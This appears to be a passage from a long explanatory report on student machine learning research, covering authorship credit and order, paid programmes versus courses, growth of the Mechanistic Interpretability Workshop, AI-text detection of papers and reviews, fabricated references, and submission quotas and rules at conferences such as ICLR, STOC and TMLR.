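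Elena's idea alone shouldn't be enough to make her an author, because a person who has never read the paper can't take responsibility for its contents. Some researchers would still name her, because they think a good question is the scarcest part of a paper. Their argument has become stronger now that AI agents can write the code and run the experiments.

Frank's payment doesn't make him an author, and neither does general supervision of the class. But suppose he reads the draft, notices that GPT-4o has been grading its own replies, and works out with the students how to regrade everything with another model. He has then contributed to both the design and the writing, so the team should invite him to be an author. Adding his name only because it might impress reviewers would be gift authorship.

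Grades make it hard for students to refuse if Frank asks to be an author in the last week of term, and by South Dakota State's definition he may be coercing them even if he doesn't mean to. The University of Rochester gives the faculty mentor or project lead the main responsibility for planning authorship and wants teams to discuss it early. A course can discuss it early and safely by stating in its syllabus that staff become authors only if they meet the same conditions as students, and by waiting until grades are in to decide who is named. Staff can endorse a team's first arXiv submission without being authors.

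### The order of the names

In machine learning, as in most of the sciences, the first author is usually the person who did the most. The University of Illinois Chicago's *Authorship Guidelines* say this person typically also wrote the first draft. The others follow in decreasing order of contribution, and a senior researcher who oversaw the work may come last. In the example, Anna ran the experiments and Carla wrote the draft, so both have a claim to first authorship.

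One solution is to ask the students. A research programme at UC Santa Cruz used evaluations by teammates to help set the order of authors. Suppose each student privately divides 100 points among the other three:

| Points from | Anna | Bilal | Carla | David |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | – | 30 | 45 | 25 |
| Bilal | 40 | – | 40 | 20 |
| Carla | 50 | 30 | – | 20 |
| David | 40 | 20 | 40 | – |
| Average | 43.3 | 26.7 | 41.7 | 21.7 |

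Anna and Carla are less than two points apart, and their teammates' scores for Anna alone differ by ten, so it is sensible to treat the two as tied. They can share first authorship, with an asterisk by both names and a note about equal contribution, and toss a coin for which name comes first. Bilal is third and David fourth. Friends may favour each other, so the team should use the points to start the discussion and can overrule them if everyone agrees.

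A team that presents the same paper at two workshops can also list a different student first at each. One paper on Algoverse's 2025 list appears this way, though that may be a mistake in the list.

Readers can learn little from the author order about who did what, so the team should also include a contribution statement of a few sentences, such as "Anna wrote the code and ran the experiments; Carla analysed the results and wrote the first draft." CSMaP requires one on its standard papers. A statement on each of Zhu's 113 papers would have settled much of the argument with Farid. If a workshop reviews papers anonymously, the students should add the statement only after the paper is accepted, because it would reveal their names.

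### When a member leaves

David has his grade and a summer job, and he stops answering messages in June. The team plans to submit to a NeurIPS workshop at the end of August. David ran the pilot and designed the control, so dropping his name would make him a ghost author. Listing him without asking is also wrong, since he hasn't approved the paper. The Journal of Emerging Investigators, which publishes school students' research, requires every author's permission before submission in its *Author Eligibility* rules.

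The team should send him the draft and a date to reply by, perhaps two weeks later. If he suggests changes, approves the paper and accepts responsibility for it, he stays an author, probably in fourth place. If he would rather not, the acknowledgements can credit him with the pilot and the control. If he doesn't reply, the team has little choice but to credit him there too.

The deadline matters because conferences freeze the author list. For its main track, NeurIPS (2025) allowed changes to the list until the abstract deadline, and after that let authors change only the order, even once the paper was accepted. An author's outdated OpenReview profile can also lead to a desk rejection, because organisers use the profiles to find conflicts of interest. Workshops may set their own rules. Authors can still change the list on a preprint by posting a new version, as the Harvard introspection team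 did when it added two people.

Leaving a project can also change the author order. If Carla leaves instead of David, and Anna runs new controls that overturn the main finding and rewrites the paper, Anna should be sole first author. Similarly, Fertig Lab, a computational biology group, may offer first authorship to the person who completes a departed colleague's project. At Concordia Infant Research Lab, undergraduates can be first authors if they stay with a project until the manuscript is written. The workshop paper is often a different paper from the class report, though a student who did most of the work for the report may still think this unfair.

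A short written agreement in the last week of term would prevent most of these disputes. It should record who wants to continue, whether the rest may go on without those who stop, how long a former member has to answer a message, and where the team keeps its code and data. Rochester strongly encourages such agreements for projects with students, because students may move on before the paper is finished.

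### A paid programme and a credit course

Zhu compares his fee to tuition for a master's degree, on a smaller scale, because students pay for mentoring, advice and computing. The comparison fits these services better than it fits the outcome, since a university can fail a student, and a master's degree doesn't depend on whether a workshop accepts the thesis. Amsterdam's students can earn a good grade even if their reproduction fails. Algoverse gives no grades, so an acceptance is the most visible result a student gets, and the company puts its acceptance rate on its home page. By contrast, LSU's *Virtual Math Research Circle* tells students that publication is not guaranteed.

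A company that depends on fees and advertises acceptances has a reason to prefer projects that will probably be accepted somewhere. It has less reason to take on a project that might end in a negative result, even if the students would learn a lot from it. However, Algoverse's mentors help with the submission itself, while course staff usually stop helping at that stage.

University courses and paid programs share some incentives. A course gets publicity from its students' papers, as Amsterdam did from its 21 acceptances and Shibaura from one. Staff may be able to list the papers on their CVs, and students want a result they can show. Submission is usually free and few people hear about a rejection, so little stops a team from submitting a paper to a third workshop after two have rejected it. In both settings, volunteer reviewers do the extra work.

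### What a workshop paper is worth

Algoverse tells prospective students that earlier authors went on to Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon, and that two of one workshop paper's four authors got into Stanford after presenting it. It doesn't say how similar students fared without the programme. Teenagers who choose to spend twelve weeks on machine learning research, and whose families can often pay $3,325 for it, would be strong applicants anyway, so the programme could have had a large effect on the two Stanford admissions or none.

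The best argument for the programme is that it widens access to research. Zhu says that when he was at Berkeley, the few research places went disproportionately to students from wealthy families. He says his scholarships have reached students in Egypt, Nepal and Ethiopia. One former participant, a community college student, believes the research helped him transfer to Berkeley. But a fee also keeps people out, and Zhu acknowledges he doesn't know how best to measure his company's effect across income levels. A class project has no extra fee, though it helps only students whose university offers the course.

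In AI safety, workshop papers count for something, but not much. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, a 2026 forum post, ranks a publication at a top conference above a preprint and notes that workshop papers carry less weight than main-track ones. It also says that first authors benefit more than their co-authors. Research fellowships use publications to choose among applicants. The post estimates that SPAR, a part-time programme, accepts about 20% of applicants, while MATS, a full-time one, accepts 5%. Based on anecdotal evidence, it estimates that the typical person accepted to a full-time fellowship has one first-author main-track paper or the equivalent.

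A student with one workshop paper has a better chance at the part-time programmes but still needs a stronger record for the full-time ones. The paper will also count for less as more applicants have one. Specialists can look up the workshop and read the contribution statement, but a university admissions officer probably won't, which is a good reason for students to name the workshop on their applications instead of writing "published at NeurIPS".

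## The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop: what the organisers received

Every workshop paper that helps a student's application also takes up the time of several volunteers. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, where eight Algoverse papers appeared in 2025, has published figures on how much time. In 2026 its program chairs ran every paper and review from its three editions through software that detects AI-written text and posted the results.

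Students probably choose mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, because they can start with a small open model and one graphics processor. The Harvard team that planted concepts in Llama worked this way, and a student in Paris applied dictionary learning to an image network in a weekend. The subject is also popular with established researchers. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno, in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, report that the 2025 edition drew over 600 people.

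### From 143 submissions to 801

The workshop received 143 submissions at ICML 2024, 320 at NeurIPS 2025 and 801 at ICML 2026. Two more doublings would bring it to about 3,200, which is roughly what the whole of ICLR received in 2022. Papers by single authors and by people who sent in several papers grew fastest:

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 143 | 801 |
| Papers with one author | 9% (about 13) | 24% (about 192) |
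| Papers whose first author was also first author on another | 6% (about 9) | 19% (about 152) |

Most of the workshop's growth came from papers with two or more authors, which more than quadrupled, from about 130 to about 609. Solo papers account for only about 27% of the increase, even though anyone can now ask an AI agent to run some experiments and write them up, and one person was first author on six papers in 2026.

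Nobody counted how many of the submissions were class projects. Most of the courses described earlier put students in groups, so their papers would mostly be co-authored, and they probably make up a small share of the co-authored papers. If ten courses the size of Harvard's had each submitted all nineteen of their projects, they would have produced 190 papers, less than a quarter of the total, and many of Harvard's nineteen were on other subjects.

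The chairs attributed the growth partly to a young field attracting more researchers and partly to AI tools that make papers easier to write, and they did not try to separate the two. Figures from theoretical computer science, an older field, suggest that the tools matter a good deal. *Explaining the New Policies*, from STOC, a leading conference in that field, reports that submissions rose in a year by 50% at SODA and 66% at ITCS, two similar conferences. The number of theorists can't have grown that fast. The same document puts submissions to ICLR 2027 at 60,000, up from 20,000 the year before.

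### Two hundred places and several hundred reviewers

ICML gave the workshop a fixed number of poster places, about 200, or one for every four submissions. The chairs did not want to reject papers that met their standard for lack of space, so they accepted more as virtual posters. Students with a virtual poster don't have to fly to Seoul, but they miss the conversations with people who stop to ask questions, which are much of what a beginner can get out of a workshop.

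The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop invited work at any stage, including papers that ICML had already accepted for its main conference. A student team with a ten-week project could therefore be competing with a paper that took a year and had already passed main-track review.

The chairs rejected 59 papers before review, which left 742. At the ratios NeurIPS recommends, those papers would have needed 2,226 reviews from 742 people, compared with at most 429 for the first edition. Its call for papers came with an appeal for volunteers.

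ACL Rolling Review handles submissions for several language-processing conferences. According to figures in *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026), its submissions grew by 62% between January and May, from 10,518 to 17,087, while its reviewers grew by 23%, from 8,633 to 10,636. More workshops wouldn't help much, because they would draw on the same reviewers, and NeurIPS already turned down over three-quarters of the workshop proposals it received for 2026.

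### Running everything through a detector

The chairs used Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether a passage reads like language model output. They split each paper into chunks, scored each chunk and flagged those above 0.75. A paper's result is the percentage of its chunks that were flagged, so a paper with five of its 20 chunks flagged gets 25%. They treated each written field of a review in the same way. Reviews are short, so their results are much coarser. A review with three chunks can only get 0, 33, 67 or 100%.

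Pangram's chief executive gave the chairs free credits to run the software. Pangram sells AI detection and benefits when people hear that AI text is common, so it helps that other researchers have tested its product. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) compared five detectors on peer reviews. Pangram caught more than 90% of the reviews that a model had written with little or no human input, and it never flagged a review that a person had written alone. But it labelled some reviews as AI-generated that people had written and then polished with a model.

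The workshop's high figures are therefore unlikely to be false alarms about purely human writing, though some may come from human drafts that a model polished. Students writing in a second language have the most reason to use a model this way, so a paper by four exchange students who did all their own thinking could get a high score.

Pangram also doesn't measure how much of the research AI did. Harvard told its students to use AI as much as they could. A team whose agents wrote all the code and ran all the experiments would score close to zero if the students wrote the paper themselves, while a team that did every experiment without AI but had a model write the paper would score close to 100%.

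### Spotlights and rejections

Over 90% of spotlights, the papers the workshop selected as its best, had less than a quarter of their text flagged as AI-generated. The share of flagged text was higher in each lower tier and highest among rejected papers. Papers that read as heavily AI-generated were accepted much less often than those that read as human-written.

Part of this pattern comes from the chairs' procedure. Before review, they ran every abstract through Pangram and checked every bibliography for fabricated references. One chair then read each flagged paper, and the chairs rejected only those with an incomprehensible abstract or egregiously fabricated citations. Since Pangram was one of the two checks, the desk-rejected papers were almost bound to score high on it. The result for spotlights is better evidence, because passing those checks isn't enough to make a paper a spotlight.

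Rewriting a generated draft by hand won't necessarily get a student's paper accepted. Experienced researchers may get better results and also prefer to write their own papers, in which case their experience would explain both the writing and the spotlight. To find out whether the wording itself matters, the chairs would have to send reviewers two versions of the same paper, one written by its authors and one by a model.

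### Generous reviews

In 2024 almost every review read as human writing. By 2026 Pangram flagged at least one chunk in half of the reviews, and every chunk in 17% of them. If each review independently has a 17% chance of being entirely flagged, a paper with three reviews has a 1 − 0.83³, or about 43%, chance of getting at least one. Such a review could be a bigger loss for a class team than a rejection. Harvard's students already felt short of feedback, and outside reviewers were supposed to finally read the paper closely.

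The chairs also found that, on heavily AI-generated papers, AI-written reviews gave an average recommendation of 3.82 and human reviews 3.08. Those averages come from different sets of papers, so the chairs then picked out 24 heavily AI-generated papers that had at least one clearly AI-written review and one clearly human one. Within the same paper, the AI-written reviews gave recommendations 1.38 points higher on average, and they also gave higher scores on all four component ratings.

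If one of a paper's three reviews is 1.38 points higher than a human would have given, the average rises by 0.46, which could get a borderline paper accepted. However, 24 papers are a small sample, and there are at least two possible explanations for the gap. Language models may favour text that resembles their own, or reviewers who have a model write their reviews may be generous to everybody. If the second explanation is right, the gap should be about as large on papers written by people.

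### Publishing rejected papers

The chairs think authors should take responsibility for whatever they put their names to, and suggest that workshops publish all submissions, including rejected ones, with the authors' names once the reviews are in. ICLR has always done this for its main conference. Reviewers still judge papers without knowing who wrote them, but authors know their names will be made public later.

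A class team has more to lose under this rule than a laboratory does. If a student's only paper has three unfavourable public reviews, it may be the first thing a PhD admissions committee finds. That is a good reason to run the missing control before submitting, but also a good reason not to submit an unfinished project with an interesting question, which is the kind of work NeurIPS says workshops are for.

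The rule has less effect on people who never plan to submit again. Someone who wants one line on a job application and then leaves the field has little reputation to protect, so publication would probably deter careful students more than careless ones. A workshop could reduce this problem by publishing rejected papers only when the first author had submitted more than one. That would exempt nearly all class teams and still cover about a fifth of the 2026 submissions.

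### Invented references

Desk rejection for fabricated references is the easiest remedy to defend, because any team, even an inexperienced one, can comply by opening every item in its bibliography. Checking 30 references at two minutes each takes an hour.

The students should do this themselves because a spot check by a teaching assistant isn't enough. Suppose three of the 30 references don't exist and the assistant picks five at random. The chance that all five are real is

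(27 × 26 × 25 × 24 × 23) / (30 × 29 × 28 × 27 × 26) ≈ 0.57

so the assistant would miss the problem more than half the time. The workshop checked every bibliography in full, and arXiv's one-year suspension applies to all the authors.

This check does not catch relevant work that a team has left out. The revised Harvard paper on introspection would have passed, even though its reference list omitted a forum post that had used nearly the same test.

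### Quotas

Organisers can also cut submissions by limiting how many each person can make. Many set a fixed number. The VLDB database conference, for example, allows an author twelve papers a year. TMLR, the journal that Amsterdam's students submit to, also has limits on authors. Nihar Shah, one of its editors-in-chief since January 2025 (TMLR, 2026), has worked out how such a limit could take account of teams.

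A fixed limit charges a person the same for a paper written alone as for one written with nine others, although both take up the same number of reviewers. Shah (2026), in *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?*, proposes giving each author a budget and charging less per person when there are more names on the paper. The cost to each of a paper's *a* authors is

f(a) = N₁/N∞ + (1 − N₁/N∞) / H(a)

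where H(a) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/a. N₁ is the number of papers someone may submit if they always work alone, and also the size of the budget. N∞ is a ceiling that nobody can pass, however many co-authors they have. A team can submit only if every member has enough budget left.

The organisers choose N₁ and N∞. In Shah's example they are 2 and 20, which gives f(a) = 0.1 + 0.9/H(a). For a student team of four, H(4) = 1 + 0.5 + 0.333 + 0.25 = 2.083, so a paper takes 0.1 + 0.432 = 0.532 from each student's allowance of 2. The team could submit three papers, and a class project uses up about a quarter of each student's allowance.

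A simpler rule would count a quarter of a four-author paper against each author's budget. Shah objects that this rewards people for adding names. He borrows a model of how readers divide credit, in which the lead author gets 1/H(a) of a paper, or 48% when there are four authors. Under equal splitting, a lead author with a budget of 2 could submit eight four-author papers and get 8 × 0.48 = 3.84 papers' worth of credit, compared with 2 for working alone. Under Shah's rule, the same author could submit three and get 1.44, which is less than for working alone.

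He also offers a looser version for organisers who find the rule too strict on large groups. They choose how many papers someone in a team of a given size should be able to submit, and the formula adjusts. In his example, someone who always works in teams of 20 could submit ten papers. The table shows how many papers a person could submit under each rule if the limit for solo authors is two.

| Rule | Four students | Four students and the instructor |
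|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | 2 | 2 |
| Cost split equally | 8 | 10 |
| Shah's rule, ceiling of 20 | 3 | 4 |
| Shah's looser version, ten papers in teams of 20 | 4 | 5 |

The looser version gives up some of the protection against padding, which Shah acknowledges.

None of these rules would be a problem for students who write one paper in a term, but they could be for an instructor who co-signs every class report. Suppose a class has nineteen groups of four and the instructor's name goes on every paper. Under the rule with a ceiling of 20, each paper uses 0.494 of the instructor's budget of 2, so all nineteen would need 9.39. After four papers the instructor has 0.02 left, so the fifth group can't submit with the instructor's name on its paper, even though its students have used little of their own budgets.

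They could take the instructor's name off. Each student's cost would rise from 0.494 to 0.532, which hardly matters to someone with one paper. The quota would push the instructor to sign only the four papers that he or she had really worked on, as the usual authorship rules already ask. The quota is unfair only when an instructor did substantial work on more than four papers, because the groups that finish last must then wait a year or leave out someone who deserves credit. Shah raises the same problem with fixed limits, under which a busy senior researcher can block junior colleagues who have submitted very little.

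Quotas also do nothing about a growing number of people who each submit once. Allowing one first-authored paper per person in 2026 would have removed between 76 and 127 of the workshop's 801 submissions, depending on how many papers each repeat author had sent in, and left more than 670. arXiv now caps authors at two submissions a month (Lemire, *Research paper overload*, 2026) but still received 42,000 new papers in October (Times Higher Education, *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*, 2026).

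### Rules for newcomers

Some conferences have aimed their limits at newcomers instead. ICLR's 2027 rules allow each author at most 20 papers, and only one paper on which no author is qualified to review. The 2027 rules at CVPR, a computer vision conference, are almost the same, with a cap of 25 papers. Qualifying at either conference depends largely on having published at a major conference, so most class teams would have no qualified author.

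ICLR justifies the rule with data from its 2026 meeting, where about 20% of submissions had no qualified reviewer among their authors. The conference desk-rejected a quarter of those. Its acceptance rate for the ones that reached reviewers was about half the rate for papers with an author on its program committee. ICLR adds that many of these papers were excellent, which is why it limits newcomers to one paper instead of excluding them.

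One paper is enough for most class teams. A student who took two project courses in a year would have to choose between the projects or add a qualifying instructor as a coauthor. ICLR recognizes that this lets established researchers trade on their status by offering their names to papers they didn't work on, and says it is watching for such arrangements. Students in a class could easily ask their instructor to lend their name, and would have good reason to.

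The pressure is stronger at ACL Rolling Review. Its *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026) requires every submission from October 2026 to come with a qualified reviewer or chair. Submissions without one enter a lottery for the remaining reviewing capacity. The organisation adopted the policy after finding that 38% of the May submissions came from authors with no available publication record. A class team would have to find a willing reviewer, most likely its instructor, or enter the lottery, which could leave either a good negative result or a careless paper unreviewed.

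All of these are rules for main conferences. Workshops set their own, so a team that hits a limit at one can try another.

### A video, a name and a five-paper limit

STOC has changed its rules the most. Its program committee of 99 researchers debated and voted on a set of experiments for the 2027 meeting, because AI tools let people make progress on open problems that they don't understand. An author can appear on at most five papers. Authors' names are visible from the start, papers must be on arXiv before the deadline, and the organisers post every submission publicly. Everyone, including reviewers, may use AI but must disclose substantial use.

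The video requirement would affect students most. Each submission needs a talk of 20 to 30 minutes that explains the problem, the result and the main ideas. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* say that an author must present it in person and appear on screen, but that production quality doesn't matter. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

STOC received 1,665 submissions despite its rules, about twice as many as in each of the two previous years. The rules may still have put some people off, since the committee had expected between 1,200 and 1,600 submissions, and perhaps many more without any limits.

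Alignment class projects wouldn't normally go to STOC, but a workshop could adopt STOC's rules. The limit of five papers per author would affect only the instructor, who could sign just five of the nineteen reports. The arXiv requirement would be harder on students, because a team that couldn't get an endorsement would miss the workshop. Disclosing AI use should be simple enough if the course allowed it.

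The video would suit class projects better than the other remedies. Students have usually just presented the work to their class, and could record a slightly longer version in an evening. If the workshop asked every team member to speak, the video would also show which of them understand the experiment. STOC requires only one author on screen, so a team of four could choose its best speaker even if the other three couldn't explain the control condition.

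Watching 801 talks of 25 minutes each would take about 334 hours. Five-minute talks would take 67 hours, which three chairs could just about manage in a week, and would be long enough for a team to explain what it measured and what it compared the result with. Reviewers who can reject a paper over a bad talk might also mark down students who are nervous or speaking in their second language, so a workshop would do better to use the videos only for papers it already had doubts about.

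TMLR plans something similar. According to its *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026), from January 2027 the journal will ask some authors to take an automated interview before it sends their papers to reviewers. It will also ask every author for a sentence or two on how the paper fits their wider plans. Undergraduates rarely have a research agenda, but one of the editors' sample answers is from a student who simply says the paper is a first project.

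The journal's standard for new work is the bigger obstacle. The editors say a paper should roughly go beyond "a typical class project report", and that this bar is rising because students can do much more in the same time with AI. If a few generic prompts to an AI agent would produce the research, the editors will count it as a class project. A reproduction report that only reruns the original code probably fails this test. The Amsterdam report is more likely to pass because it moved the fishing game to a shared house, a setting someone had to devise.

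A class team can still use a workshop as a first step toward a journal paper. TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* allow a submission to overlap with the authors' earlier work from workshops that are publicly non-archival. The students could submit the class report to the workshop, use the reviews to find what was missing, and send TMLR a more ambitious paper some months later.

### Reviews that a course could give back

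Instructors who encourage submissions could also supply some of the reviewers. At three reviews per paper, a course that sends five papers to workshops needs fifteen reviews. Harvard's course had an instructor and four teaching fellows, and if each of them reviewed three papers by other people, they would write as many reviews as those five papers need.

Students could learn to do some of this reviewing. Stanford's students already practise on each other's projects, and ACL Rolling Review plans to build a mentoring system for people who aren't yet qualified to review. A student who had reviewed under supervision might be ready to review three workshop papers a year later. Until then, course staff would have to do the reviewing. If all nineteen of Harvard's groups had submitted, at three reviews per submission, its five staff would have had to write 57 reviews, more than eleven each, and would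 probably have thought harder about which groups to encourage.
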